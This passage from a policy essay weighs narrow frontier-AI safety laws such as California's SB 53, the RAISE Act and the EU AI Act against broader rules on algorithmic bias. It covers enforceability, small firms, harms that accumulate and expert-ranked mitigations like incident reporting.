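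The law's precise numbers help enforcement less than they seem to, because the law covers a "foreseeable" risk of 50 deaths, which someone has to estimate before anything happens. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model creates such a risk. A regulator can easily check whether a company published a framework and followed it, but a legislature could impose the same kind of duty for discrimination by requiring companies to publish how they test for it and report what they find. Enforceability is therefore a good reason to make duties specific, but a weaker reason to leave bias out.

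California's legislators also wanted to spare small firms, and wrote in their findings that attention should go to the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This makes sense for risks that grow with a model's capabilities, but it works badly for the benefits system, because a small contractor with a simple program can underpay 20,000 people as easily as OpenAI could. SB 53 wouldn't cover that contractor even if bias were added to it, which is a reason for a separate law about how agencies use AI.

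Most state AI laws and proposals focus on "bias, discrimination, or consumer deception", according to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm that contrasts them with the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act leaves companies' duties under other laws intact. On this view, a narrow safety law covers risks that discrimination law does not, without weakening it. But overlapping rules can conflict, as the Council of the EU noted when it amended the AI Act in 2026.

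The argument from existing law is strong when that law works, but the claimants in the example may never learn that the system underpaid them, in which case they can't sue. Discrimination law is usually enforced after somebody complains, whereas the frontier laws require a company to look for dangers before it releases a model, a check that benefits few victims of biased systems.

The EU's AI Act isn't yet fully in force. Its duties on systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits until December 2027. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. Until the delayed rules apply, a developer may have to assess whether its model might escape human control, while the supplier of a benefits system doesn't have to meet the act's main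 requirements. National discrimination law still protects the claimants.

Kyle's assurance that his department handles bias has a similar weakness. The Fairness Innovation Challenge can fund better methods, but it can't inspect a welfare agency or order repayments. A minister who removes a subject from one institute's remit could name another body with the staff and powers to deal with it, and if one exists, claimants lose little from the institute's new name.

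A narrow scope can also exclude some extreme risks. The three states count only harm from a single incident, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe consists of many incidents, each below the threshold. A hundred cyberattacks that each destroyed $50 million in property would cause $5 billion in damage, but none would count. European regulators have slightly more freedom to address such accumulated harm, because under the code a risk's ability to set off other risks is one sign that it may be systemic.

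Critics who think a focus on extreme risks suits the industry can point out that the states adopted the companies' own kind of framework. But shortly before the final vote on SB 53, the industry trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to the California State Assembly, though Assembly staff noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

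The choice between broad and narrow laws may matter less for some duties than for others. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields that included AI safety, weapons, democracy and discrimination. Three of the 27 measures stood out as effective and feasible: sharing safety incident reports, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. These are expert opinions, and nobody has shown how much harm the measures prevent. Still, a legislature that already requires incident reports could extend them to serious discrimination at modest cost, and require the expensive tests for weapons and cyberattacks only from the few companies with the most advanced models.
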